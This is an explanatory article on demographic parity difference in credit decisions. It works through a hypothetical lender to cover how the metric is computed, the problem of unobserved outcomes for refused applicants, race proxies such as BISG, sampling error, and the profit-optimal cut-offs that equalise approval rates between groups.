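# Demographic parity difference in credit decisions: what it measures, what it rewards and the objections to it

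## How does a lender's model decide, and in what ways can it be wrong?

Demographic parity difference compares how a decision system treats different groups of people, such as men and women or Black and white applicants. In lending, it is the gap between the highest and lowest approval rates among the groups, where a group's approval rate is the share of its applicants who get the loan. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the study of unjustified inequalities that automated decisions can produce, use it widely, but many of them object to it as a target for lenders, mainly because it doesn't account for who would repay. Judging that objection requires knowing how lenders make decisions and how those decisions can be wrong.

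### From application to decision

A lender has to decide on a loan before knowing whether the applicant will repay it. Lenders commonly rely on a scoring model, a formula fitted to the records of past borrowers. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) builds two such models from a public data set of 150,000 borrowers. Each record has ten features, including monthly income and the number of times the borrower has paid 30 to 59 days late. It also shows whether the borrower defaulted, which in this data set means falling more than 90 days behind. The paper leaves out two features, age and number of dependents, for ethical reasons.

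To build a scorecard by hand, an analyst divides borrowers into bins on each feature and calculates the share of defaulters in each bin. An applicant gains points for being in a bin with few defaulters and loses points for being in one with many, so a higher income usually raises the total and a record of late payments lowers it. In a typical scorecard, the total, s, represents the logarithm of the odds of repayment. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts it into a probability, so a total of 0 gives a 50% probability of repayment and a total of 0.405 gives 60%. Newer models often replace the bins with many small decision trees, but they also produce one probability per applicant.

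A cut-off then turns the probability into a decision. Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026), in *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper from the French financial supervisor, describe this as the most common arrangement: the lender refuses applicants who score below the threshold and approves those above it. Four letters are enough to write it down:

- **G** is the applicant's group.
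- **R** is the predicted probability that the applicant will repay.
- **D** is the decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.
- **Y** is repayment, 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if the applicant defaults.

With a cut-off t, D = 1 whenever R is at least t. Y describes what an applicant does with a loan, or would do with one, so refused applicants also have a Y, even though nobody observes it.

### Setting the cut-off

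If the cut-off is too low, the lender approves many people who default, and if it is too high, the lender rejects many who would have repaid. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, illustrates this trade-off with an imaginary bank that makes $300 on each repaid loan and loses $700 on each default. If a repaid loan earns g and a default costs c, the expected profit on an applicant who repays with probability R is gR − c(1 − R). This is zero at the break-even cut-off, R = c/(g + c), which is 70% for the imaginary bank. *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, assumes for illustration that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, which puts the break-even cut-off at about 86%.

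Actual lenders have more options than a single cut-off on a single probability. They can charge a risky applicant more or lend a smaller amount, and some add fixed rules. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reports a hard floor on the credit score in the 2014 records of Lending Club, a US online lending platform. The lowest score among funded loans was 662, and 66% of the declined applications were below it. The single cut-off is still close enough to practice to show where the difficulties with group comparisons come from.

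### A lender with two groups of applicants

A hypothetical lender has 600 applicants from group A and 600 from group B, all asking for the same loan. Group A has 100 applicants in each ten-point band of repayment probability from 40% to 100%, and group B has 100 in each band from 20% to 80%. For simplicity, everyone in a band has the probability at its midpoint, and the predictions are exactly right, so 65 of the 100 people in the 60–70% band would repay. A repaid loan earns the lender 2 and a default costs it 3, so the lender breaks even when the probability of repayment is 3/(2 + 3), or 60%.

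| Band | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Repayers per 100 loans | Profit per 100 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 0 | 100 | 25 | −175 |
| 30–40% | 0 | 100 | 35 | −125 |
| 40–50% | 100 | 100 | 45 | −75 |
| 50–60% | 100 | 100 | 55 | −25 |
| 60–70% | 100 | 100 | 65 | 25 |
| 70–80% | 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 80–90% | 100 | 0 | 85 | 125 |
| 90–100% | 100 | 0 | 95 | 175 |

In total, 420 applicants in group A and 300 in group B would repay. A group's base rate, P(Y = 1 | G), is the share of its applicants who would repay, which is 70% for group A and 50% for group B. These groups are invented, but differences of this sort also exist between real groups. *Classification* uses Federal Reserve data from 2003 on 174,047 people in the United States, in which the distribution of credit scores depends strongly on race.

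A lender that wants the most profit approves every band that makes money and no other, whichever group the applicants come from. At a single cut-off of 60% the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 400 (67%) | 200 (33%) |
| Approved and repay | 320 | 140 |
| Approved and default | 80 | 60 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 100 | 160 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 100 | 240 |
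| Profit | 400 | 100 |

Total profit is 500. Moving the cut-off ten points in either direction, for both groups, lowers it to 450.

### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

The lender in the example makes 400 mistakes on 1,200 applicants, approving 140 people who default and refusing 260 who would have repaid. The model's probabilities are correct by construction, so these mistakes don't come from a fault in the model. Among applicants with a 65% probability of repaying, 35 in 100 will default, and the applications don't show which ones.

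Models fitted to actual loans do about as well as the invented lender. *CredWise* (2026) trained a model on data from 2007 to 2016 and tested it on data from 2018, where it classified 65% of cases correctly. Only 26% of the cases it marked as defaults were defaults. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen repayer gets a better score than a randomly chosen defaulter, was 0.71. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect ranking. The invented lender, with both groups pooled, gets 67% of its decisions right and has an AUC of about 0.73.

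Chhun and colleagues point out that a wrong refusal deprives someone of an opportunity, while a wrong approval can leave a borrower with too much debt, and that a stricter threshold reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong refusals. If the lender in the example raised its cut-off to 70%, wrong approvals would fall from 140 to 70 and wrong refusals would rise from 260 to 390.

For comparing groups, counts are less useful than rates, and the choice of denominator matters a good deal. Among the people who would repay, the lender approves 320 of 420 in group A and 140 of 300 in group B. This approval rate among those who would repay, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G), is 76% in A and 47% in B. Statisticians call it the true positive rate. Its counterpart, the false positive rate, is the approval rate among those who would default: 80 of 180 in A, or 44%, and 60 of 300 in B, or 20%. (Many credit researchers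 label default as the "positive" outcome, which swaps the meaning of these terms, and *Classification* warns that this is a frequent source of confusion.)

The repayment rate among approved borrowers, P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G), is 80% in group A (320 of 400) and 70% in group B (140 of 200).

The lender refuses more than half of the group B applicants who would repay, so it seems to treat B badly. But approved borrowers in B also default more often than those in A, which makes the lender seem more lenient with B. The lender applied the same cut-off to everyone, and both gaps come from how each group's applicants are distributed above and below it. Group A has 200 people in the bands above 80%, who raise the average repayment rate among its approved borrowers, while group B has many likely defaulters and a fair number of repayers in the low bands.

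What counts as a mistake is also partly a matter of convention. A borrower who falls 100 days behind and then repays in full is a defaulter under the 90-day definition. The Federal Reserve data use a broader measure, under which serious lateness on any account, not only on a new loan, makes a person a bad risk. *Classification* notes that any single yes-or-no measure of performance typically oversimplifies, because defaults differ in how much the lender recovers and how long it waits.

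### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Fairness researchers sort most group comparisons under three principles, and *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) singles these out as particularly relevant to credit:

- **Independence** holds when the decision or score is statistically independent of group membership, which for decisions means equal approval rates.
- **Separation** holds when, among people with the same actual outcome, the decision is independent of group.
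- **Sufficiency** holds when, among people with the same decision or score, the actual outcome is independent of group.

With a single cut-off, the lender in the example violates independence because it approves 67% of one group and 33% of the other. It also violates separation, because it approves 76% of those who would repay in the first group and 47% in the second. The score R satisfies sufficiency, since 65 in 100 people in the 60–70% band repay in both groups, but the decision D does not, since 80% of approved applicants repay in the first group and 70% in the second. A lender generally cannot satisfy all three principles when the groups' base rates of repayment differ.

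### Outcomes the lender never sees

The example shows how refused applicants would have behaved, which no lender can see. The lender learns whether its 600 approved borrowers repay, but it never learns that 260 of the 600 people it refused would have repaid. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) calls this the "selective labels problem", in which the data for judging a decision system come from the system itself.

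The gap in the data particularly distorts comparisons between groups. If the lender estimated base rates from the loans it made, it would find 80% for A and 70% for B instead of the true 70% and 50%, which would halve the difference between the groups. It could not calculate the approval rate among applicants who would repay, because the denominator includes refused applicants who would have repaid, and the lender cannot identify them. Any figure for separation in lending therefore depends on an estimate of whether refused applicants would have repaid.

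Repayment outcomes are often missing for most applications. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 53,367 loans that Lending Club issued in 2012, of which 8,644 defaulted, and 337,277 rejected applications. Repayment is unknown for the rejected applications, which make up 86% of the total. The application data are not fully comparable either, because the amount recorded for an issued loan can reflect a reduction by the lender, while the amount recorded for a rejected application is what the applicant requested.

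A lender can test whether its accepted borrowers resemble its applicants in general by approving some applicants at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a company that did this with small loans in Spain. Of the 39,579 borrowers accepted in the ordinary way, 39% fell at least three months behind, compared with 66% of the 1,967 applicants approved at random. This is strong evidence that accepted borrowers are a poor guide to applicants in general, though the gap would presumably be smaller for a lender with fewer high-risk applicants. The 66% rate also shows why lenders rarely approve applicants at random.

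A model tested only on accepted borrowers will look better than it is. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, such a test estimated that 1.4% of future approvals would be bad loans, when the true share was about 21%.

Most lenders have to rely on reject inference, which means guessing how refused applicants would have behaved and adding the guesses to the data. Kozodoi and colleagues compared several methods on the Spanish loans, testing each on the random sample. Ignoring the refused applicants gave an AUC of 0.80. Treating them all as defaulters lowered it to 0.67, and the researchers' own method, which did best, raised it to 0.82. They conclude that reject inference has modest potential to improve a model.

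Bücker raises a more basic objection, that the data may not show whether refused applicants would have repaid. A German bank received 9,780 applications, accepted 4,000 and recorded 169 defaults. The share of applicants who were bad risks could therefore be anywhere from 1.7%, if all the refused applicants would have repaid, to 61%, if none would have. To narrow that range, statisticians look for a characteristic that predicts repayment but has no influence of its own on acceptance. An earlier analysis of the same bank, which Bücker co-wrote, used months at the current address. This had no detectable influence of its own on acceptance, but Bücker now finds that it hardly predicted repayment either. Of the 13 characteristics on the bank's scorecard, only the credit bureau score predicted repayment strongly, and it also strongly influenced acceptance. Lending Club's 1.8 million applications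 from 2014 contained no better candidate. Bücker argues that this was inevitable, because a lender trying to avoid defaults will use whatever predicts them.

Approval rates can be calculated from G and D alone, without any of these estimates. The lender has a decision on file for every applicant, including those it rejected.

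## What does demographic parity difference measure?

A lender can calculate demographic parity difference by counting. With two groups, the signed version is one approval rate minus the other:

P(D = 1 | G = A) − P(D = 1 | G = B)

The lender in the running example approves two-thirds of group A and one-third of group B at its cut-off of 60%, so the demographic parity difference is 33 percentage points. The absolute version of the measure drops the sign, so it doesn't show which group has the higher approval rate.

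With more than two groups, Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for assessing fairness, subtracts the smallest approval rate from the largest:

max P(D = 1 | G = g) − min P(D = 1 | G = g), over all groups g

The result runs from 0, when all groups have the same rate, to 1. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* gives an example with three groups whose positive rates are 75%, 50% and 50%, so the difference is 0.25. Groups with rates between the highest and lowest don't affect the result. A lender with approval rates of 70%, 70%, 70% and 40% has the same difference, 0.30, as one with rates of 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%.

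The PyTorch library's *DemographicParityDifference* function returns the largest difference between any two subgroups, which is the same number Fairlearn returns by default. Both functions require the actual outcomes as an input but don't use them in the calculation. Fairlearn can also compare each group with the overall approval rate. In the running example the overall rate is 50%, so this option gives 17 points instead of 33.

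The largest-minus-smallest version is never negative, so it doesn't show which group has the lower approval rate. The signed version does, and *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) reports it as the "parity gap". The sign matters when a lender tracks the figure over time, because the absolute difference doesn't change if a 5-point gap in favour of one group becomes a 5-point gap in favour of the other.

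### Where the measure came from

Researchers used this measure before it had its current name. The computer scientists Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer used the signed version in 2010 to score classifiers for discrimination. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) calls that version "demographic disparity" or the "Calders-Verwer gap". *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) credits the definition of demographic parity, the condition that the rates are equal, to a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) lists papers from 2012 to 2021 that measure departures from parity by the gap in positive rates, and describes the gap as a de facto standard.

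Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, attribute the measure's wide use to its not needing a reliable record of outcomes. In their hypothetical example, a bank with too many mortgage applications uses a model to choose which ones its staff will investigate. The bank can compare groups at that first stage, years before anyone repays or defaults. It could also compare them at the final decision, where the difference may not be the same, so anyone reporting a figure should say which decision it refers to.

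### Difference and ratio

The ratio version divides one approval rate by another. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) extends it to many groups by dividing the smallest rate by the largest, so a result of 1 means equal rates. Employers and courts mostly use the ratio in hiring cases, where four-fifths is a common threshold.

The difference and the ratio can move apart. The running example shows this if the lender changes its cut-off but keeps it the same for both groups:

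| Cut-off | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B | Difference | Ratio of approval rates | Ratio of refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 67% | 33 points | 0.67 | 0 |
| 60% | 67% | 33% | 33 points | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 33% | 0% | 33 points | 0 | 0.67 |

As the lender becomes stricter, the difference stays at 33 points, whether one compares approval rates or refusal rates, while the ratio of approval rates falls to zero. The ratio of refusal rates, shown in the last column as the smaller divided by the larger, rises. The stricter lender therefore seems to treat the groups less equally if one uses the ratio of approval rates, but more equally if one uses the ratio of refusal rates.

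The difference also shows how many more group B applicants would get loans if the lender approved them at group A's rate. At each of the three cut-offs, that number is 200, or 33% of the group's 600 applicants. But the difference alone doesn't show that at a cut-off of 80% nobody in group B gets a loan. It can also look trivial when approvals are rare. If a lender approves 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is one percentage point, even though applicants in the first group are twice as likely to be approved. Reporting both approval rates avoids the problem.

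### When a zero difference means independence

For a yes/no decision, independence comes to the same thing as a difference of zero, and the algebra is short. Let G be 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B. Let p be group A's share of all applicants, and let a and b be the two approval rates. The product DG is 1 only for approved members of group A, so its average is pa. The overall approval rate is pa + (1 − p)b. The covariance of D and G, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, is therefore:

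Cov(D, G) = pa − p[pa + (1 − p)b] = p(1 − p)(a − b)

In the running example, p is one-half and a − b is one-third, so the covariance is 0.083. Since p(1 − p) is positive whenever both groups have applicants, the covariance is zero exactly when the difference is zero.

Zero covariance guarantees independence for two yes/no variables, though not for variables in general. Here, zero covariance means that the share of applicants who are both in group A and approved equals group A's share of applicants multiplied by the overall approval rate. The shares for the other three combinations of group and decision follow by subtraction, and each also equals the group's share multiplied by the overall rate of that decision. With more than two groups, the decision is independent of group when every group's approval rate equals the overall rate, so the difference between the largest and smallest approval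 rates is again zero.

The factor p(1 − p) is also a reason to report the difference rather than the covariance. If group B made up only 2% of applicants, a 33-point difference would produce a covariance of 0.0065, which looks negligible. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, make the general point that the strength of the statistical dependence between groups and predictions doesn't measure the size of the disparity between groups.

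### Scores need more than equal rates

A zero difference in decisions doesn't mean that the underlying scores are independent of group. Independence requires the scores to have the same distribution in both groups, as Chhun and colleagues note. Approval rates would then have to match at every possible cut-off, not only the one the lender uses.

Han and colleagues give an example with four people. Two belong to one group and have scores of 0.35 and 0.55, and two belong to another and have scores of 0.45 and 0.65. A cut-off of 0.5 selects one person from each group, so the difference is zero. A cut-off of 0.6 selects one of two from the second group and nobody from the first, and the difference jumps to 0.5. (The paper prints 0.67, apparently by mistake.)

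Comparing average scores instead isn't much better. In another of their examples, one group has six people who all score 0.5, and the other has four people who score 0.4 and one who scores 0.9. Both averages are 0.5, although four of the five people in the second group score below everyone in the first.

They propose two measures that are zero only if the whole distributions match:

- **ABCC**, the area between the cumulative distribution curves, is the average of the absolute demographic parity difference over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. It runs from 0 to 1.
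- **ABPC**, the area between the probability density curves, adds up how much more common each score is in one group than in the other. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 2, for distributions that don't overlap.

The lender in the running example has an ABCC of 0.20. This is lower than the difference of 0.33 at its usual cut-off because the average includes very low cut-offs, where everyone gets a loan, and very high ones, where no one does. Its ABPC is 0.67, since a third of group A scores above everyone in group B and a third of group B scores below everyone in group A.

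Both ideas had precedents. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) lists the average over cut-offs under an earlier name, strong pairwise demographic parity. It also describes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which for two groups is the largest gap at any cut-off. That gap is 0.33 for the lender in the running example.

Whether a model appears to satisfy demographic parity can depend on the measure. Han and colleagues trained models on the Adult data set of 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained one model with a penalty for differences in average score between racial groups, which cut that difference from 20.0 points to 0.8. But the difference in positive predictions only fell from 19.3 points to 14.2, and the ABCC from 20.0 to 10.8, because the model had matched the groups' average scores but not the distributions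 of their scores.

The case for the new measures is weaker for a lender with one fixed cut-off. That cut-off determines which applicants are accepted, but ABCC gives equal weight to every cut-off, including those no lender would choose. The distributions matter more if the lender often changes its cut-off or uses the score to set the interest rate.

### Several credit tiers

Many lenders offer different rates or amounts to different borrowers, so their decisions have more than two possible outcomes. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, use a version of demographic parity in which every outcome must be equally common in every group. To measure departures from it, they take the gap for each outcome k and each pair of groups, and report the largest:

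max |P(D = k | G = g) − P(D = k | G = h)|, over all outcomes k and all groups g and h

Suppose the lender approves the 400 most promising applicants in each group but charges a higher interest rate to anyone whose probability of repayment is below 60%. All 400 approved applicants in group A pay the standard rate. In group B, 200 pay the standard rate and 200 pay the higher one. The approval rates are equal, so the ordinary difference is zero. The three-outcome version is 33 points, because 67% of group A's applicants get a loan at the standard rate and only 33% of group B's do.

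Grazioso and colleagues warn about this kind of loss when an analyst compares one outcome with all the others combined. But their own measure ignores the order of the tiers, so a 33-point gap between two similar interest rates counts as much as a 33-point gap between the best rate and a refusal.

### Sampling error

A lender that only wants to describe last year's decisions can calculate the difference exactly. Uncertainty enters when it treats last year's applicants as a sample and wants to know how its model treats such applicants in general. The standard error of the difference is then

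√[a(1 − a)/n₁ + b(1 − b)/n₂]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. With 600 applicants in each group, the running lender's difference is 33 points give or take about 5. With 30 in each group, the margin is about 24 points, so the data would be compatible with anything from 9 points to 57.

With groups that small, an auditor can easily miss a real difference. If the approval rates lie on either side of 50%, the true difference has to be about 35 points before a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting it. Chhun and colleagues stress that finding no significant difference in a small group doesn't prove fairness, and they advise lenders to report the smallest difference their data could have revealed. They also note that training involves chance, so training the same model twice on the same data can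 produce two different gaps, and the standard error leaves out this variation. For the most critical systems, they recommend repeating the training.

Testing many groups creates the opposite risk, a false alarm. If a lender treats 20 subgroups identically and an analyst tests each one at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Looking at many subgroups is still worthwhile, because a model can have equal approval rates for men and women overall while putting women under 25 at a serious disadvantage.

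### Why many small groups inflate the gap

The largest-minus-smallest formula also tends to overstate the difference when there are many groups. Chance raises some measured approval rates and lowers others, and the formula uses only the highest and lowest. If a lender had an 80% chance of approving each applicant, and there were 100 groups of 50 applicants, the measured difference would average about 28 percentage points.

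Lum and colleagues showed this upward bias in a simulation. They split 5,000 people evenly into groups, varying the number of groups from 5 to 150, gave each group a true rate, and compared the true disparity with the measured one. All six summary measures they tested, including the difference between the largest and smallest rates, overstated the disparity, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups. An analyst who compared 15 age groups with 40 language groups could therefore conclude that a model treats people less equally by language than by age, even when the true disparities are the same.

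This problem arises quickly in real data sets. In the Adult data, many groups defined by race and ten-year age band contain a single person. The approval rate of a group of one is either 0% or 100%, so two such groups can produce a difference of 100 percentage points.

Lum and colleagues propose measuring the variance of the groups' rates instead. The expected variance of the measured rates is the true variance plus the average squared standard error, so an analyst can estimate that error term and subtract it. Confidence intervals need a second correction because the usual method, the bootstrap, repeatedly resamples the data, and each resample adds noise. In simulations with no true disparity and equal group sizes, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 99.7% of the time with the second correction and never without it.

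When applied to a model trained on the Adult data, the method made the most difference to the true positive rate, which is the measure used for equal opportunity. The corrected intervals included zero disparity, while the uncorrected ones didn't. The method had less effect on the selection rate, which is used to calculate demographic parity difference, presumably because the selection rate is based on everyone in a group and the true positive rate only on those with a positive outcome.

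*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) keeps the gap but counts only the part that sampling noise can't plausibly explain. If the interval includes zero, the gap counts as zero. Under the simple intervals above, the 33-point gap in our running example would count as about 28 points with 600 applicants in each group and about 9 with 30. This prevents false alarms, but the same treatment counts for less when the group is small. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that single estimates become meaningless as groups get smaller, while measures that lower the standard of fairness to make estimation possible risk being morally inadequate. A lender can at least publish the number of applicants and an interval alongside each approval rate.

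### When the lender doesn't know applicants' race

In the United States, lenders often don't know which group each applicant belongs to. *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*, a 2014 report from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), explains that auto lenders and most other non-mortgage lenders are generally not allowed to collect demographic information. Regulators and researchers therefore have to estimate race from other data, usually with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

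BISG starts with census figures for the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to each racial group. It multiplies each share by the probability that a member of that group lives in the applicant's area, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The weights are 0.6 × 1 and 0.4 × 4, which gives a 27% probability that the applicant is white and 73% that the applicant is Black. The calculation assumes that, within a racial group, surname is unrelated to where a person lives.

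Zhang (2018), in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, compared BISG with proxies based on location, surname or a simpler combination of the two, using mortgage data, where lenders report race. BISG came closest to the reported race, but it is still often wrong. *STRATA* (2025) gives an error rate of 15.1% on Florida voter records and cites evidence that BISG often misclassifies members of racial minorities as white if they live in affluent neighbourhoods.

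These errors are more troublesome than random ones, because affluence also affects who gets a loan. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The richer one has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the lender approves all of them. The poorer one has the reverse mix, and the lender refuses everyone. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a difference of 40 points. An analyst who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood would find rates of 100% and 0%, a difference of 100 points.

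One alternative is to use the probabilities as weights, so that each resident of the richer neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in one group and 0.3 of a person in the other. In this example, weighting gives the correct 40 points, but only because the lender approves both groups at the same rate within each neighbourhood. In a second example, the lender approves more people in the richer neighbourhood but favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. The true difference is 10 points, but assigning people to their neighbourhood's majority group gives 46 and weighting gives about 18.

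Chen and colleagues then estimated race from census tract alone for about 17 million US mortgage records from 2011 and 2012, which also include self-reported race. Assigning applicants to a group whenever their estimated probability of belonging to it passed a threshold overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting applicants by that probability understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and raised the share of applicants left unclassified from 6.5% to 63%. The overstatement arose mainly because the threshold selected Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts where their own group predominates, and these applicants had lower approval rates than those who lived elsewhere.

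In small-business lending, by contrast, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors* that BISG made large errors for Black Americans, which reduced the measured racial disparities in approval rates by 43%. The reduction was greater for traditional lenders than for fintech lenders, so it would also distort comparisons between them. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) proposes that the studies that found overestimates did so because differences between neighbourhoods outweighed differences within them. An auditor who has only BISG estimates can't assume that they overstate the disparity or that they understate it.

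*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that weighting by standard BISG probabilities gives biased estimates unless the outcome is independent of race among people with the same surname, location and other recorded characteristics. In lending, the estimate is therefore reliable only if outcomes don't differ by race among otherwise similar applicants, which is often what the auditor wants to find out. The paper proposes a method that instead assumes surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. In a later version, McCartan, Fisher and their co-authors report that this method reduced error by up to 84% in a test on North Carolina voter records. That test estimated racial differences in party registration, so it is only indirect evidence about loans.

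*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that proxy information alone generally can't determine the disparity. Suppose an auditor of the second pair of neighbourhoods knows only each one's racial mix and number of approvals (73 and 27). The true difference could be anything from 94 points in favour of the advantaged group to 14 points in favour of the disadvantaged group. Surnames would narrow the range, but the auditor would usually need further assumptions to get a single figure.

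### Who applies

The difference depends on who applies, even with perfect records of race and thousands of applicants. If the 200 members of group B with repayment probabilities below 40% never applied to the lender in the running example, it would still approve 200 people in group B, but out of 400 applicants instead of 600. The group's approval rate would rise to 50% and the difference would halve to 17 percentage points, with no additional loans. A lender could produce this effect by advertising less to people it expects to refuse.

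Outreach can have the opposite effect. Suppose a campaign brings in 300 more applicants from group B and the lender approves 50 of them. Group B now gets 250 loans instead of 200, but its approval rate falls to 28% and the difference grows to 39 points.

Chhun and colleagues give the extreme case of an insurer that accepts only men as customers. Its pricing could be perfectly fair to men and women, but no woman would benefit. They conclude that fairness among one institution's customers doesn't guarantee fairness in the population, because products, prices and advertising influence who becomes a customer.

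A market can have a large demographic parity difference even when each lender in it has a difference of zero. Suppose one lender approves 80% of its applicants in both groups and another approves 40% in both. If 900 of 1,000 applicants in group A go to the first lender, 900 of 1,000 in group B go to the second, and the rest of each group go to the other lender, 76% of group A and 44% of group B get a loan. The market has a difference of 32 points, which neither lender could detect from its own records.

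## What behaviour does the metric reward?

A lender can bring the demographic parity difference to zero with very different policies. The calculation uses only the number of applicants and approvals in each group, so the result doesn't depend on which applicants in each group the lender approves, or on whether the shared approval rate is high or low. The table shows the results of several policies in the running example. "Best" means most likely to repay, and the figures for lotteries are averages over many draws.

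| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Difference | Defaults | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off of 60% | 400 | 200 | 33 points | 140 | 500 |
| Best 300 in each group | 300 | 300 | 0 | 150 | 450 |
| Best 400 in each group | 400 | 400 | 0 | 240 | 400 |
| Best 200 in each group | 200 | 200 | 0 | 80 | 400 |
| Best 300 in A, lottery for 300 places in B | 300 | 300 | 0 | 195 | 225 |
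| Lottery for 300 places in each group | 300 | 300 | 0 | 240 | 0 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference is the same whether a lender approves the 300 most reliable applicants in each group or picks 300 from each group at random. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, note that constant decisions and pure noise trivially satisfy demographic parity, and they consider neither of them practical or fair. Separation has the same weakness. A lottery with the same odds for everyone satisfies it because repayers have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do defaulters.

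What a lender does to reach zero therefore depends on what else it wants. Most lenders want profit.

### The most profitable way to equalise approval rates

Once a lender has set an approval rate for a group, it profits most by ranking the group's applicants by how likely they are to repay and approving from the top. Replacing an approved applicant with a refused one who is more likely to repay raises profit without changing the approval rate. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) shows that, similarly, a court that must detain the same proportion of each group before trial does best to detain the riskiest defendants in each. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) shows that ranking can also benefit borrowers. If applicants with higher scores gain more from a loan on average, approving from the top gives the group the largest average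 gain possible at that approval rate.

The lender still has to choose the rate that both groups will share. As before, a repaid loan earns g, a default costs c, group A's share of applicants is p, and the two approval rates are a and b. The standard method is to put a price, λ, on the gap and maximise

average profit per applicant − λ(a − b)

One more approval has a bigger effect on the approval rate of a small group than on that of a large one. The price therefore works out as a charge of λ/p on each approval in group A and a credit of λ/(1 − p) on each approval in group B. The lender should approve a member of A if the expected profit, gR − c(1 − R), is at least λ/p, and a member of B if it is at least −λ/(1 − p). Solving for R gives the two cut-offs:

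Group A: R ≥ c/(g + c) + λ/[p(g + c)]

Group B: R ≥ c/(g + c) − λ/[(1 − p)(g + c)]

The first term in each line is the break-even cut-off. The lender raises λ from zero, moving the cut-offs apart until the approval rates match. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves that rules of this form are optimal, including when the lender only has to bring the gap below some limit. With more than two groups, each group has its own λ, and these add up to zero, so some cut-offs rise and others fall.

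In the running example, g + c is 5 and p is 0.5, so a λ of 0.25 moves each cut-off by ten points, to 70% for group A and 50% for group B. With these cut-offs, the lender approves the best 300 applicants in each group.

The policy changes the outcome for 200 people compared with the single cut-off. In group A, 100 applicants with a 65% probability of repaying lose their loans, while 100 applicants in group B with a 55% probability gain one. The lender still makes 600 loans, but ten more of them default and its profit falls by 50. Every applicant who loses a loan was more likely to repay than every applicant who gains one, and critics find this the hardest part of the policy to accept.

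The smaller group's cut-off moves further. If probabilities varied evenly within each band, instead of everyone having the midpoint, and group B had 150 applicants rather than 600, with the same spread of probabilities, the best cut-offs would be 64% for A and 44% for B. The lender would approve 60% of each group. Raising B's approval rate by ten points would then take only 15 extra loans, while lowering A's by ten points would mean turning away 60 people, most of them profitable. In Liu and colleagues' formulation, the expected profits on the last person approved in each group, weighted by the groups' shares of applicants, must cancel out. They do here because the last loan in A earns 0.2, the last in B loses 0.8, and A has four times as many applicants.

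Closing the gap also becomes more expensive as it narrows. With two groups of 600 and the same even spread, the first half of the 33-point gap would cost the lender 12.5 and the second half 37.5, because the lender first changes its decisions on applicants near break-even and then has to change clearer ones. Zeng and colleagues prove that the cost of each further reduction never falls as the gap closes.

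### If the lender can't use group membership

Separate cut-offs require the lender to consider each applicant's group, which may be illegal. Suppose instead that the lender sees only the probability of repayment and treats everyone in a band alike. The groups have equal numbers in the four bands from 40% to 80%, so approvals in those bands can't change the difference. Only group A has applicants above 80%, and only group B has applicants below 40%. To equalise the rates, the lender has to approve as many people below 40% as above 80%.

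The most profitable policy that does this earns 250. It approves the 30–40% band, the bands from 60% to 80% and the 90–100% band, but refuses the 80–90% band even though it approves lower ones. If the lender also requires that a better score never lower an applicant's chance of approval, the only policies left are those that give every applicant the same chance.

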